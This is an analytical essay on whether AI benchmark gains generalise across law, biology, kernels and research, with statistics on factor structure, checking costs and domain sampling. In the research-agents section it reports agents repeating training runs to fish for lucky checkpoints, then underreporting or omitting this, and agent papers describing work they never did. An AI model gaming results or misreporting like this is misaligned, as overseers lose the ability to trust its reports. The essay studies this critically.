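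Krakauer argues that the common factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. With only four models, the first component would explain at least a third of the variation even in random numbers, so the drop is only weak evidence of a change.

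A model's average score still predicts much of its performance on other benchmarks. Zhu predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from the other eleven benchmarks in the set. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, compared with 81% for three factors. The three factors predicted better than the average under the best-fitting statistical methods but worse under others, so the evidence for abilities beyond a single general one is real but modest.

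Other studies have found more variation outside the common factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identified eight factors, using a less strict rule for deciding how many to keep. *DEPART* (2026) analyses multilingual tests. In one group of its results, a model's overall level typically differs from the average by about 6 points, while its score on a particular benchmark typically differs by about 12 points from what its overall level and the benchmark's difficulty would suggest. Some of this variation is probably measurement noise rather than skill. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*, warn that such noise is substantial in leaderboard scores.

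Epoch AI found a more recognisable pattern in its second component, though the component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of the form

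expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 88%.

Epoch AI estimates these values together from 41 benchmarks. It doesn't need scores for every model on every benchmark, because the scores of models tested on the same two benchmarks show which is harder. For example, GPT-5 mini, which has an ECI of about 142 in Epoch AI's data, scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath must be harder. Epoch AI can then place a model tested only on FrontierMath on the same scale as one tested only on the easier problems.

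Epoch set the index's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it requires at least four benchmark scores for each model. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that agents could complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Epoch has since adopted a Bayesian version, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

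The index can underestimate or overestimate a tuned agent. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain. For example, tuning a legal agent on a benchmark outside the index would barely raise its ECI. Epoch also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate their models. A legal agent tuned on a benchmark in the index would get a higher ECI without having become generally better.

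### Two models in law and biology

GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked in opposite orders in Noeri's biology and law tests. Sol led by 11.1 points on the biology benchmark LABBench2, and Opus led by 10.8 points on Harvey's legal benchmark, LAB. Each gap is roughly three times its standard error, so neither is likely to be due to luck. This suggests that no single factor explains all the differences in scores, because the same model would then lead in both domains.

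Two other evaluators have tested the models on Harvey's private legal tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses Harvey's harness with some improvements. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also gives no credit for a document with a seriously misleading invention in it. Neither found Opus ahead:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LABBench2, run by Noeri | 81.4% | 70.3% |
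| Harvey LAB v1.0, run by Noeri | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Harvey LAB v1.1, run by Vals AI | 12.1% | 9.2% |
| Harvey LAB v1.1, run by Artificial Analysis | 11.1% | Outside the top 15 |

The two models are nearly tied in Vals AI's results, only three or four tasks apart out of 120, whereas Opus has a large lead in Noeri's. The evaluators used different tasks, harnesses, graders and reasoning settings, any of which could explain the discrepancy. The reversal between law and biology may therefore reflect Noeri's set-up more than a stable difference between the models.

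The benchmark owners' tables cover older models, so they don't settle whether scores rise together. In May, Harvey reported that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 4.2% of its private tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%. On LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues list GPT-5.2 at 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 52% when both have tools. This looks like the same split, but the two tables use different OpenAI models and the gap in law is only 2.1 percentage points. Without tools, both models score about 35% on LABBench2, so GPT-5.2's lead there seems to come from better tool use rather than greater knowledge of biology.

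Results on one biology benchmark also don't represent the whole field. On BixBench3, where agents must reproduce the analyses in published studies, Koch and colleagues now list Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and GPT-6 Sol, an earlier version of OpenAI's model, at 47%. With only 20 studies, that difference is too small to show which model is better.

Claude Fable 5.2 is a clearer exception to the common factor. It has the record ECI, but it passed 5.0% of the legal tasks in Vals AI's test and came 37th of 44, while Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1%. That gap is about 26 tasks out of 120, far more than chance would produce. However, the test exaggerates the gap because a draft must meet every criterion to pass. In Artificial Analysis' version, Fable 5.2 met 91.0% of the criteria but passed 7.2% of the tasks.

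Other domains also have different leaders. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested leading models on work in eleven fields. Claude Opus 5.5 did best in chip design, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and AI research. Kan and colleagues think Gemini's lead in biology probably comes from weaker safety filters, which block fewer of its answers. If so, part of the apparent difference in ability comes from what the companies allow their models to do.

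### Why tuning can break the pattern

Scores in different domains rise together across models because developers train newer models with more data, more computing power and better methods, which improve most abilities at once. Height and vocabulary also rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Likewise, tuning an agent can improve it in one domain without improving it in others.

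Take model C from the invented table, which scores 40 in law and 50 in biology. The line that best fits the five models is

biology = 50 + 0.9 × (law − 40)

Suppose a developer gives model C a harness with a text classifier for criminal charges, like the one in SIA, and its law score rises to 60. The line predicts a biology score of 68, but the actual score stays at 50 because the classifier doesn't help with biology. In the factor formula, the developer has raised e for law without changing g. One tuned agent would hardly affect the correlation in a dataset of several hundred models, so the correlation could stay at 0.9 even though the prediction for this agent was 18 points too high.

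Real systems also improve in one domain in ways that may not transfer to others. OpenAI's Astra for Law passed 20.8% of the legal tasks in Artificial Analysis' test, compared with 15.0% for the general GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference was seven tasks, so some of it may be luck. If the rest comes from a built-in legal search index, it won't improve gene data analysis. Thomson Reuters' models got worse at programming after legal and tax training.

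The correlation between ordinary models' scores in different domains might come partly from targeted work. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities, which rise together because customers want them all and developers pay for the work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

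Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch calls this pattern "Claudiness" and takes it as slight evidence that scores in different domains rise together because developers work on many domains at once, rather than because the domains draw on one general ability. A stronger test would take an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for and check whether the models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain.

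### When tuning could raise the common factor

A defender of SIA-like systems could reply that the effects of tuning need not be so narrow. An agent tuned on legal work might learn to plan before acting, use its tools properly and check an answer before submitting it, all of which help on most agent tasks. In that case g would rise, and so would scores on benchmarks that played no part in the tuning.

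The factor formula gives a prediction for each case. If tuning raises the common factor by Δg and the part specific to law by Δe, then

gain in law = λ(law) × Δg + Δe

gain on an untouched test t = λ(t) × Δg

with all gains in standard deviations. If model C's 20-point gain in law came entirely from the common factor, its biology score should rise by 20 points and its programming score by 19. If the gain were entirely specific to law, neither would change. A rise of about five points in both would mean that roughly a quarter of the legal gain was general.

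To tell these cases apart, researchers should compare the original and tuned agents, under the same conditions, on several benchmarks not used in the tuning. They should choose ones with high loadings before seeing any results. Higher scores on nearly all of them, with gains roughly in proportion to their loadings, would be good evidence that the common factor had risen. If only the long tasks with tools improved, the agent would have gained a narrower skill, which could still be useful in many jobs.

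Researchers have to leave the tuned benchmark out of the comparison, since its own gain would raise any average that included it. Benchmarks on which the agent already scores close to 0% or 100% also help little, because their scores barely change when the agent's ability does. With a harness like SIA's legal one, researchers would have to transfer only the general parts to other domains, such as any code for planning and checking.

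The test also needs enough cases to detect a partial effect. With 120 cases per benchmark and scores near 50%, the difference between two agents' scores has a margin of error of about 13 points if their results are independent. The test could therefore detect the full 20-point rise in biology but not a five-point one. Finding no clear change would rule out a mostly general gain, but not a small general component.

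## From benchmark scores to legal, engineering and laboratory work

An agent can improve on many benchmarks and still save its users little time or money. A benchmark task comes with instructions, materials and a rule for judging answers. In an office or a laboratory, people usually have to supply these themselves.

The lawyer whose client wants to buy a company would face several such problems. The client may ask only whether the deal is safe, so the lawyer has to find out what the client is worried about. An important fact, such as a quarrel between the company and its main supplier, may not be in any document. Somebody has to check the agent's memo before the client relies on it. If the seller takes three weeks to answer questions, getting the memo in a minute instead of a day won't bring the sale forward much.

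Developers' own tests can miss such problems. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but much worse in hospitals.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a job takes a person r hours, checking an agent's attempt at it takes c hours, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the person has to do the job from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

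c + (1 − p) × r

If a lawyer has to check all of an agent's work and redo whatever it gets wrong, the agent saves time only if checking takes less than its success rate multiplied by the time the lawyer would need to do the work alone. In Noeri's tests on Harvey's legal benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 18.5% of matters in full. At that success rate, a memo that takes a lawyer ten hours to write would have to be checked in less than 1.85 hours. At the 40.5% that Noeri's tuned model reached, the limit is just over four hours. Proper checking could easily take longer than four hours, because the lawyer has to read the contracts to notice that a clause is missing from the memo.

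The formula underestimates the benefit when a failed draft needs only another hour's work, and overestimates it when the lawyer overlooks mistakes, since the harm they do can far outweigh the time saved.

### A faster kernel in a whole program

Kernels are easier to check than legal memos, but a faster kernel speeds up only part of a program. Amdahl's law gives the resulting speedup for the whole program.

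Let T be the program's runtime and f the share of it that the kernel takes. If the kernel becomes s times as fast, its part falls from fT to fT/s, while the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old runtime by the new one gives

speedup = T / ((1 − f)T + fT/s) = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a kernel takes 20% of a program's runtime and becomes four times as fast, the program becomes about 1.18 times as fast (1/(0.8 + 0.05)). Even if the kernel took no time, the program would be only 1.25 times as fast (1/0.8). After the fourfold improvement, the kernel accounts for about 6% of the runtime, so there is little reason to keep working on it.

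By the same arithmetic, SIA's record on TriMul is worth much less in a whole program. If a protein program spent 20% of its time on this step using the plain PyTorch code (10,154 microseconds), TTT-Discover's kernel (1,161 microseconds) would make the program 1.215 times as fast, and SIA's kernel (1,017 microseconds) would make it 1.219 times as fast. SIA's kernel takes 12.4% less time than TTT-Discover's, but using it instead would shorten the whole program's runtime by only about 0.3%.

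A small speedup can save a lot of money when a program is expensive to run. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which reduced the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that this kernel took roughly 5% of the training time. In a large training run, a 1% reduction still saves a great deal of processor time.

Companies can also benefit because agents write kernels faster than engineers do. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that Meta uses to write kernels for its own chips and other companies' processors. The system produced correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and processor that Meta tested, and cut development time from weeks to hours. At two weeks per combination, one engineer would need about 20 working years to write the whole set.

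Meta also reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads. This range gives little information about the typical gain, and Amdahl's law applies here too. If a kernel that takes 20% of a program's runtime became 17 times as fast, the whole program would become only 1.23 times as fast. But the system already runs in services that handle hundreds of trillions of model predictions a day, which is much better evidence of practical value than a record on one fixed calculation.

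### Law students with AI help

For legal work, the best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign who may use AI. These trials measure how much AI helps a person, not how well an agent works alone. This matters because a person can correct a flawed draft that would fail a benchmark.

The first trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), used GPT-4. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 law students each drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without the model. Graders did not know who had used it. The model saved a lot of time but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most. Fast and slow students saved about the same amount of time.

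Newer tools improved quality more clearly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes a trial in which upper-level law students did six tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, or without AI. Both tools significantly improved the work. AI World (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks, which at equal quality would cut the time per task by 28% to 58%. Work done with Vincent AI contained about as many invented facts or sources as work done without AI, but o1-preview introduced new ones, although it also deepened the analysis.

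Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 upper-level students combined legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it in the early stages did not weaken the students' later understanding of the law. But stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, according to AI and the Future of Law's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on the trial. Fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the AI's suggestions may explain this.

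These trials are good evidence that AI helps law students with self-contained tasks, but weaker evidence about experienced lawyers, who may gain less, as the stronger students did in the first trial. The trials also don't measure how much faster a whole matter gets done. If drafting takes 30% of the time on a matter, and the rest goes on meetings, negotiation and waiting for other people, then drafting 2.4 times as fast with AI makes the whole matter only 1.21 times as fast.

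None of the trials compared an agent tuned on a legal benchmark with the same agent before tuning. Such a trial could give half the lawyers the original agent and half the tuned one, then compare the quality of their work and the total time they took, including checking. Without such a trial, nobody knows how much of a gain on a benchmark like Harvey's would carry over to work in a law firm.

### From biology questions to laboratory work

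In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). METR adds that it was unclear whether such a model could help beginners do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of molecular biology tasks. Half of them could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports as its main result that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it.

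With about 77 people in each group, those percentages correspond to four and five people. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 other comparisons. This suggests a modest benefit, though the comparisons involve the same people and so aren't 17 independent pieces of evidence. The trial rules out a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it can't show how much current models would help.

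AI has helped beginners far more with biology tasks on a computer than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with language models did better than those with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts. A likely reason is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. A model can give good advice about a failed experiment only if the beginner describes the right details.

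Researchers are also starting to test agents' proposals in the laboratory. OpenAI tested a model's changes to Gibson assembly, a standard method for joining pieces of DNA. The reaction takes place in a single tube at one temperature, and OpenAI chose it partly because researchers can clearly measure how much of the desired product it makes. A laboratory test like this is much stronger evidence than a computer-based score, but it still covers only the part of biology where there is an obvious number to improve. For SIA's denoising program, the equivalent test would be to predict which genes differ between two groups of cells and then measure those genes in new samples.

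### Where the extra output goes

In software development, a large gain at one stage can shrink before it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. The number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

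Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how well one can replace the other. At zero, the two are like cars and steering wheels, and having more of one is useless without more of the other. A simple formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the work that people still do, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, which is a 180% increase, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of A would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

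Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and with the same equal shares it would predict a 47% rise. The bottleneck in software therefore seems tighter than Amdahl's law alone would suggest, perhaps because extra code creates extra work for the people who review it. The study is not a randomised trial, so some of the rise in commits may reflect which developers chose to adopt the tools, but that wouldn't explain why the gain in releases is so much smaller.

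Scientists describe a similar bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of this time back into research. But nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The respondents also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output. These are scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI tools, led the study.

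A laboratory can benefit from extra hypotheses even if its backlog grows. Suppose it can test 10 hypotheses a month and AI raises the number of new ones from 10 to 15. The backlog grows by five a month and the laboratory still completes 10 tests, but it can now choose the best 10 of 15. The benefit depends on how well the scientists, or their AI tools, can tell which hypotheses are promising.

Checking is also common in everyday use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. The true share is probably higher, because the messages don't include checks scientists make on their own.

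### Paid freelance projects

Whole projects are a better guide to economic value than single tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do, and measured how often the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

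This is a big practical change under the formula for checking. At a success rate of 2.5%, an agent saves time only if checking its work takes less than a fortieth of the time needed to do the project. At 41.3%, checking can take up to two fifths of that time. A client can often see within minutes whether a logo or a short animation is good enough, but checking a financial model for hidden errors may take nearly as long as building it.

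The rise of 38.8 points in about a year is strong evidence that AI is improving on more than artificial tests. But success varies a lot between kinds of work. The same model passed only 5.0% of the legal matters in Vals AI's stricter test. Freelance projects also tend to be easier to hand over than other work, because the client has already decided what to ask for and a stranger can do the job without knowing the company.

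### Open-ended research

Research is harder to hand over to an agent because part of the job is deciding what would count as a good answer. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning method as good as one from a recent paper that the underlying model has never seen. In the first version, the paper's method was SDPO, which trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

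Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal running time, the part that counted achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have copied even that from earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look better through luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report. Sol didn't mention them. The researchers therefore had to check every result, which reduces the value of delegating the work to the models.

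Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but none matched the original method's score. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Agents therefore have difficulty carrying out a research idea well, not just thinking of one. These results come from one research problem, so the percentages could be very different for another.

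*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on human experts rather than a benchmark score to judge agents' work. The researchers gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and GPU time for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

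The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering without help, repairing faulty rented processors, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable and resembled those of the original authors.

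The agents' problems began when their first experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five hours. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, after testing them mostly on small or artificial datasets, and then argued that no good method existed. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of designing better experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

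Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only two papers, that the reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and that the reviewers may have favoured their own approach to the question. Some of the team had also argued publicly that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. To test whether the harness had caused the failures, the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. That agent used a better dataset but failed in much the same ways, and spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

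Their results also bear on whether a system like SIA could optimise research itself, which would require a verifier that can tell good papers from bad ones. The agents' own AI reviewer was right never to accept a draft, but an outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early versions. Neither paper was good, so the experiment couldn't show whether any of the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

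*Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger study, found the same low success rate in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that conflicted with its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such problem in their agents' final papers. Some helper agents misreported results, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five cases. A harness that enforces such checks may therefore reduce misreporting by research agents without making their research more original.

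### Fast progress and a remaining gap

Agents do much better when they are given the research problem and a number to improve. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight machine-learning problems. Each model decided what to try, and the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing time for experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost. With only eight problems, the 2.3 figure is uncertain, and its 95% range runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

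The rate of progress on these problems, and any forecast based on it, depends heavily on the measure used. Measured by computing time saved, leading models have doubled their advantage about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Measured by final score, the doubling time is still about 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than those capabilities will. The studies of software and science fit this view well, since in both cases a large gain in one activity moved the bottleneck to another.

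The evidence for a gap is fairly strong, because agents fell well short on InnovationEval, the two unpublished papers and the national laboratories' problems, which used different judges and covered different fields. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The main result the essay cites is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which covers only a few months of model releases, and all three people who wrote the essay also worked on that study. An accept-or-reject verdict can also hide progress, as Harvey's all-or-nothing rule does. Owen and Bye are not enthusiastic about their agents' results, but they believe that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

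Systems like SIA could widen the gap between verifiable tasks and open-ended work, because they can only optimise tasks that have a verifier. Agents are already improving fastest on those tasks, and the gains from these systems would help with open-ended work only if they transferred.

The gap is hard to measure over time because once a paper is public, later models may learn its answer in training. This seems to have happened with SDPO, and the paper on personas is now public too. Each new generation of agents therefore needs new questions, so a higher score could mean either that the agents have improved or that the new questions are easier. Researchers could reduce this problem by keeping some questions unpublished and giving them to an older and a newer model at the same time.

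## How many domains a general claim needs

SIA beat the previous best in three domains, few enough that the choice of domains could affect the conclusion. The choice matters more when gains vary widely from one domain to another. Statisticians deal with this by treating the tested domains as a sample from a larger population of domains.

Whoever makes a general claim has to define the population of domains it covers, which could be every domain in which a computer can score the result, or all professional work. SIA's three domains can only be a sample of the first population, because the system needs a verifier. The required number of domains follows from the same arithmetic whether the claim is about one frozen agent or a method for improving agents.

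### The average gain

Suppose researchers pick k domains at random, test n cases in each and average the k gains. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, is

V = s_d²/k + s_i²/(kn)

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the true gains across domains, and s_i is the standard deviation of the gain across cases within a domain. The gain on a single case is 100 points if the new version corrects a wrong answer, −100 if it makes a right one wrong, and zero otherwise. If tuning corrects 15% of the cases and makes 5% wrong, the average gain is 10 points and s_i is about 44. The second term shrinks as the total number of cases grows, but the first shrinks only as the number of domains grows.

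With s_d at 8 points and s_i at 45, three ways of using 3,000 cases give very different precision:

| Design | Variance from domains | Variance from cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 domain of 3,000 cases | 64.0 | 0.7 | 8.0 points |
| 3 domains of 1,000 cases | 21.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 points |
| 30 domains of 100 cases | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 points |

Even with unlimited cases, three domains would leave a standard error of 4.6 points. Extra cases cannot replace extra domains.

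The value of 8 is illustrative but realistic. On eight benchmarks, Noeri's tuned systems scored between 1.4 points below and 22 points above the better of two commercial models, and the standard deviation of these differences is 8.3 points.

The usual margin of error on a benchmark score covers only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of similar questions. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asks the narrower question of how much of a benchmark someone has to run to tell which of two agents would win on the full benchmark. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified, where they repair software, required 90%, and on the related SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough. Neither calculation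 covers a different benchmark, and Huang notes that claims about future tasks need another statistical model.

A fair objection is that a new domain costs far more than a new case, since it needs its own data and verifier. If setting up a domain costs c_d and running a case costs c_i, the best number of cases per domain is

n = (s_i/s_d) × √(c_d/c_i)

If setting up a domain costs as much as running 400 cases, the most efficient number of cases per domain is about 112. Researchers could test eight domains with 125 cases each for the same cost as three domains with 1,000 each, which would cut the standard error from 4.7 to 3.2 points. Adding domains therefore helps less at equal cost than at equal numbers of cases, but the advantage is still substantial.

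### Generalisability theory

Educational researchers faced the same problem long before AI benchmarks existed. A pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the questions set and the person marking. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on generalisability theory in 1963, and with Harinder Nanda they developed it in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory replaces a single "measurement error" with a separate variance for each source of error. Researchers estimate these variances in a first study, then use them to plan a better test.

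Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, give an example from psychiatry. Two interviewers each questioned 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors, which the researchers wanted to measure, was 1.84. The variance from interviewers disagreeing about particular survivors was almost as large, at 1.82. For raters it was only 0.27, and unexplained variance was 1.58. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between people:

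G = 1.84 / (1.84 + 1.82/n_i + 0.27/n_r + 1.58/(n_i n_r))

With two interviewers and two raters, G is 0.56. Doubling the raters raises it to 0.61, and even an unlimited number of raters would raise it only to 0.67. Doubling the interviewers instead raises it to 0.70. Testing more cases in the same three domains likewise has a limited effect, because the main problem is the small number of domains.

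According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), educational researchers found in the 1990s that a person's score on a test of practical skill depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so a dependable score needs many tasks.

AI benchmarks behave similarly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks, mainly to find out how reliably the benchmarks rank models. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding tasks to a single benchmark often barely raised it. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, an unlimited number of tasks would raise the coefficient only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the ranking depends so much on which harness the models use. Hardy and colleagues studied differences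 between models, not gains from tuning, so their results support the reasoning behind the formula but don't provide a value for s_d. They also warn that a result that is reliable across benchmarks need not hold for real-world uses.

More benchmarks don't always make a general claim reliable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models on four safety benchmarks with four harnesses, and about 59% of the variance came from models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, and was projected to reach only 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses. But the analysis included only five models, and the 95% interval around the 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88. Shavelson and Webb describe such unstable estimates as a major weakness of generalizability theory.

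Any estimate of s_d from a few domains has the same weakness. If the gains in three domains have a standard deviation of 8 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 50 points. With 12 domains and the same standard deviation, the range narrows to between 6 and 14 points.

### The gain in the next domain

A hospital or law firm considering a system cares less about the system's average gain across domains than about the gain in its own domain, and the two can differ greatly. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) compares eight real trials of a medical treatment, which gave consistent results, with 80 invented trials whose results vary widely but give the same average effect with the same standard error. A doctor could use the average from the real trials as a forecast, but in the invented set the treatment might help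 in one hospital and harm in the next.

If the k measured gains have mean m and standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the gain in one more domain is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root stands for the new domain's own departure from the average, and 1/k for the uncertainty in the average. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 4.30 for three domains, 2.20 for 12 and 1.96 for an unlimited number, because a few domains give such a poor estimate of the spread. With a mean gain of 10 points and a standard deviation of 8, the results are:

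| Domains tested | Average gain | Gain in the next domain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 ± 20 | 10 ± 40 |
| 12 | 10 ± 5 | 10 ± 18 |
| 30 | 10 ± 3 | 10 ± 17 |
| Unlimited | 10 ± 0 | 10 ± 16 |

After three domains, a loss of 30 points in the fourth would be consistent with the data. After 12, the average gain is clearly positive, but performance could still fall in the next domain. Testing more domains makes little difference to the forecast, because the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between domains. If gains follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 8, performance falls in about one domain in nine, however precisely researchers know the average.

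These intervals are rough. Higgins and colleagues use k − 2 degrees of freedom, which would widen the interval for three domains to 117 points either way, more than an accuracy score can change. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) says the choice of k − 2 has no convincing theoretical basis. It also finds that with few studies, the 95% coverage holds only on average across many such intervals. Most cover nearly everything, while some cover far too little.

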